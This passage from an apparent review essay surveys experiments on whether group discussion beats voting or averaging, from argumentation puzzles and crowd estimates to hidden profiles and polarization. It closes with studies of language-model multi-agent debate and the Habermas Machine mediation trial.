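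The students also seem to have understood the answer rather than just deferred to someone. Of the 55 whose groups got it right, 31 then solved two new puzzles of the same kind on their own. In another experiment, Trouche and colleagues removed the speaker by showing 42 students printed arguments that other people had given for their answers to short arithmetic puzzles. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched 45% of the time, and nobody switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

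Discussion works less well on some problems. When 151 ten-year-olds tried three arithmetic problems, groups with at least one correct member got the right answer in 14 of 15 cases on the first two problems, but in only 8 of 13 on the third.

*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, reports an experiment that separates arguments from positions more directly. In large groups, the counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. The second condition resembles the models of repeated averaging.

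All of these puzzles have an answer that one person can demonstrate to another. Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak, in *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, used two tasks that have no such answer. In one, a group had received a gift of tokens and decided how many of its own to send back, from 0 to 10. In the other, it chose between safer and riskier lotteries. Each of the 130 group members first wrote down privately what they would choose for the group. They then talked face to face in groups of five, with no experimenter in the room and no voting rule, and made a joint decision.

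Over 156 gift decisions and 78 lottery tasks, the groups' choices fitted a weighted average of members' initial opinions. The median member always had a significant influence, as did some other members, usually those near the median. A rule that uses only starting positions therefore predicts the average outcome of discussion fairly well in these tasks.

Still, when members moved to new groups, their private choices had shifted towards their previous group's decision, most of all among people who had started at the extremes. Nobody in the new group would see who had made which choice, so social pressure is an unlikely explanation. Ambrus and colleagues conclude that the groups had persuaded people as well as bargained with them, though they cannot tell how.

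### Estimates and voting rules

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment at a 2015 event in Buenos Aires. A speaker asked an audience of 5,180 people eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. After everyone had written down their estimates, people formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Then everyone answered all eight again alone.

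The researchers had complete data for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial estimates. When people revised their estimates on the four questions that nobody had discussed, the average's error fell by less than 3%, so a second chance to think does not explain the improvement.

Navajas and colleagues also tested whether the groups were applying a simple rule. They calculated what each group would have answered under seven rules, including the mean, the median, the most confident member's estimate and an average weighted by confidence. The groups' actual answers were more accurate than those from any of the seven rules. This is good evidence that the groups weren't using those rules, though they could have used an untested rule.

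Afterwards, 100 students went through the same procedure in a laboratory and rated how they had reached agreement, on a scale from 0 to 10. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" averaged 7.7, whereas averaging their estimates scored between 3.5 and 5.0, depending on the question. The students may have overstated how much they reasoned. Stafford describes a set of experiments that provide better evidence in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*. Some groups watched a video with instructions to break a hard estimate into smaller ones, and others watched one with instructions to share their numbers. The groups told to break the estimate down did better by about a quarter of a standard deviation. People working alone did not get the same benefit from that advice.

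In the Buenos Aires experiment, the answers of one or two groups were no more accurate than the average of their members' five or ten initial estimates, so the result does not show that a single discussion is more accurate than a crowd. Discussion made estimates more alike within each group but pushed the groups further apart, so the groups' errors could partly cancel out when the researchers averaged their answers. Elster worried that errors that spread through a group don't cancel. Keeping the groups small and separate limits that spread, but the procedure still needs a rule for combining the groups' answers.

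Game theorists disagree about how voting rules affect the discussion before a vote. Austen-Smith and Feddersen showed that unanimity can give jurors a reason to lie, while Gerardi and Yariv proved that groups free to talk could reach the same outcomes under almost any rule. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups decide by simple majority, by two-thirds majority or unanimously. Members had common interests in some groups and conflicting interests in others.

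Without discussion, the three rules produced clearly different outcomes, in the directions theory predicts. With discussion, the differences shrank and decisions became more efficient in every condition. Participants sent their messages publicly and consistently revealed their private information. These results are closer to Gerardi and Yariv's theorem, though part of what Goeree and Yariv observed may simply reflect participants' honesty. Talking was also free, and differences between the voting rules reappeared in later experiments that charged for it.

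### Answers that no member brought

The three Swiss groups that abandoned a unanimous wrong answer are a small sample. *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) provides a larger one, with 500 online discussions among 1,579 people working on the Wason selection task, a standard problem in the psychology of reasoning. For example, four cards might show A, K, 4 and 7, and participants must decide which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people pick A and 4. The correct choice is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

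Participants answered alone, talked in a chat window for about five to seven minutes and then answered again. The share of correct answers rose from 11% to 33%. In 43.8% of the groups where somebody ended with the correct answer, nobody had started with it. Those groups used a larger share of their messages for reasoning (43.8%, coincidentally the same figure) than groups where someone already knew the answer (37.8%), and a smaller share for proposing solutions.

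Lone members who were right did not dominate as they had in Switzerland, and only 35% of them convinced anyone else. But groups talked a correct member out of the answer in only 4% of all discussions. Some of the difference from the Swiss results may be because the Swiss students sat together and had to agree, while these participants were paid strangers on the internet who could each submit any answer they liked.

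It would be easy to make too much of the 43.8%. Nobody in this experiment tried the task twice without talking, so some participants might have found the answer on a second attempt anyway. And a new answer doesn't always need a discussion. Suppose three members make these choices:

| | A | K | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Turn | Leave | Turn | Turn |
| Member 2 | Turn | Turn | Leave | Turn |
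| Member 3 | Turn | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| Majority | Turn | Leave | Leave | Turn |

None of the three is right, but a vote on each card gives the correct answer, A and 7. Voting this way would not help a group whose members all make the usual mistake of picking A and 4. Because Karadzhov and colleagues have published the discussions, other researchers could count how many of the new answers a vote on each card would have produced.

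The psychologist Patrick Laughlin used a harder task that people can't solve by luck. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in a secret order. On each trial, the solver proposes a sum in letters, gets the result in letters, guesses at the code and learns whether the guess is right. A good sum can reveal a lot. Adding all ten letters, for instance, must give 45, so the first letter of the reply stands for 4 and the second for 5.

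*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), by Laughlin and co-authors, compared groups with the same number of people working separately. The study included 760 students, according to Scientific American. Groups of three, four and five proposed more complex sums and needed fewer trials than the best individuals. Pairs did not outperform the best individuals, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (2006), by Wiley and Jensen, also found that groups of three beat the best individuals on arithmetic puzzles with letters for digits.

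Comparing a group with its best member is a demanding test, because a rule that selects one member's solution can do no better than the best member, even if it always identifies that person. These groups did better, so they must have combined or produced ideas while working. But every possible code and every choice of cards in the Wason task was on the list from the start. In the terms used for budgets and statements, these groups found latent options.

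*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, reports six studies in which participants estimated how well individuals and groups would do on the Wason task. Most participants underestimated the benefit of discussion, and so did specialists. A committee that votes early to save time may therefore be giving up more than its members think.

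### Where discussion fails

Suppose a committee of three is choosing between X and Y. X has three merits, and each member knows a different one. Y has two merits, and everybody knows both. Each member sees two merits for Y and one for X, so all three prefer Y, although X is better. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. Any rule that respects unanimity picks Y, and the members would discover the mistake only by pooling what they know.

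In a 1985 study, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose a candidate for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate, but fewer than a quarter did when each member knew only some of his strengths. A 2012 review of 65 such studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups whose information was divided in this way, called a hidden profile, were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information.

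Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each member mentions any given fact they know with probability $p$, and $k$ members know it, the chance that it comes up is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each member has a probability $p$ of 0.3 of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three members know comes up 66% of the time and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. X's three merits, each known to only one member, all come up in fewer than 3% of discussions. But a vote without discussion would usually choose the wrong option here too, so these experiments mainly show discussion failing to correct a mistake.

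Discussion seems to yield fewer ideas than working alone. In 1958, Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block at Yale asked some students to brainstorm in groups of four and others to work on the same problems alone. The pooled lists of four people who had worked alone, with duplicates removed, contained nearly twice as many ideas as a group had produced together, and more ideas that nobody else had thought of. In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced much of the loss to only one person being able to speak at a time. People forget or drop ideas while they wait.

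This is a problem for the view that discussion is best at producing new options. A committee that wants a long list should probably have its members write separately first. However, the usual rules of brainstorming forbid criticism, and in Hitchcock and colleagues' framework criticism prompts new proposals. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2004 that American and French groups did better when told to debate and criticise one another's ideas than when they followed the traditional instructions. The experiments also measure how many ideas people produce, not whether any of them would settle a disagreement. In Follett's example, a single idea, opening the window in the next room, was enough to do that.

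Discussion among people who already lean the same way can push them further in that direction, an effect called *group polarization*. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about sixty people from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discuss climate policy, affirmative action and civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. Most groups became more extreme, and their members' views became more alike. Deliberative polls instead use random samples.

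Some shifts that look like polarization may come from the way groups combine opinions. Suppose five people would return 0, 1, 2, 5 and 7 tokens. Their average is 3, but a group that settles on the median returns 2, so it appears more selfish than its members are on average. Ambrus and colleagues think this explains most of the difference they saw between groups and individuals, since opinions in both of their tasks were similarly lopsided. The Colorado result is harder to explain this way because people's private opinions changed.

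The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion tends to help when members share an aim but disagree. The Swiss students met both conditions. In a hidden profile, members share an aim but agree too early, and the Colorado groups had little disagreement.

### Language models that debate, vote and mediate

Researchers have run similar comparisons with language models. In a typical *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. A majority vote then decides the final answer. Choi, Zhu and Li tested this on seven benchmarks in *Debate or Vote* (2025) and found that most of the improvement came from the vote, which the copies could have held without debating.

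They also gave a reason to expect this. Picture a copy's belief as a bag of ten tokens, six for the right answer and four for a wrong one. It answers by drawing a token at random, so it is right 60% of the time. Five such copies each answer, and every copy adds a token to its bag for each of the five answers. On average, three of the new tokens are for the right answer, so the expected share is

$$\frac{6+3}{10+5}=0.6$$

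The debate may make a copy more or less accurate in a particular case, but it doesn't change accuracy on average. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*. Voting does help, because the majority of five independent answers is right about 68% of the time. In this example, a vote after the debate is right slightly less often, about 67.5% of the time, because the copies have become more likely to share mistakes.

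The argument assumes that a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one, but Trouche and colleagues found that people often moved towards a correct argument and almost never away from one. If models could also tell good arguments from bad, the expected share of right answers would rise with each round. Choi, Zhu and Li found that debate worked better when they biased the updates towards correction. The result therefore doesn't rule out useful debate, even among models, but it implies that a debate can beat a vote only if it moves participants towards right answers more than towards wrong ones.

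Whether a system corrects its mistakes through debate may depend on how capable it is. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares people, working in groups of three or four, with models as judges of debates. The people corrected their mistakes, but the weaker models didn't.

Models are also imperfect stand-ins for people in discussions. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared simulated groups with the real groups in the 500 DeliData conversations and found that the simulated groups agreed more than the real ones did. This is a reason to be cautious about mediation systems tested only on simulated members.

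In 2024, Michael Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the results of a trial of one such system, the *Habermas Machine*, with more than 5,000 participants in Britain. In small groups, each participant wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose a winner by counting those predicted rankings as votes. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

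Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to converge. This achievement is more modest than the machine's name suggests, because participants never spoke to one another and so couldn't ask for each other's reasons or respond to them. But they did criticise a text that none of them had written and see it change in response, which goes beyond voting on a fixed list. Later work, such as Chooi and colleagues' proportional vetoes, has concentrated on keeping statements from leaving minorities out.

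### Disputes without an answer key

The Habermas Machine trial is unusual because its questions were about values and its options were not fixed in advance. Most experiments that favour discussion use puzzles or estimates, because researchers can score the answers. The replay of DeliData also had 20 students, in five groups, discuss the ethics of using AI in hiring. The researchers treated these discussions as exploratory because, without a correct answer, they could not say whether anyone had improved.

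In the Swiss experiment, a member of one group found the expected answer about Paul, Linda and Patrick, but the group did not adopt it. Its members argued that "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone, since widowers and people in civil unions don't clearly fit either description. Trouche and colleagues thought this defensible and left the group out of their analysis, which was reasonable in a study of logic. A study of new options would need to record such cases, because the group had noticed a possibility that the people who set the question had not allowed for.

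Each of the other experiments lacks something such a study needs. The gift and lottery tasks involve real differences in preference, but the choices are fixed and lie on a single scale. Brainstorming lets people suggest anything, but nobody has to agree on a decision. Deliberative polls deal with real political disputes, but participants rank options the organisers wrote.

A more direct test would give people a dispute like the one in Follett's library and let them write their own options. Some groups would talk, while others would only exchange written proposals and vote. Researchers could check whether anyone had privately listed the final option beforehand, and ask each member in private whether they preferred it to their original demand. The test would need only the members' own rankings from before and after, so the dispute would not have to have a correct answer.
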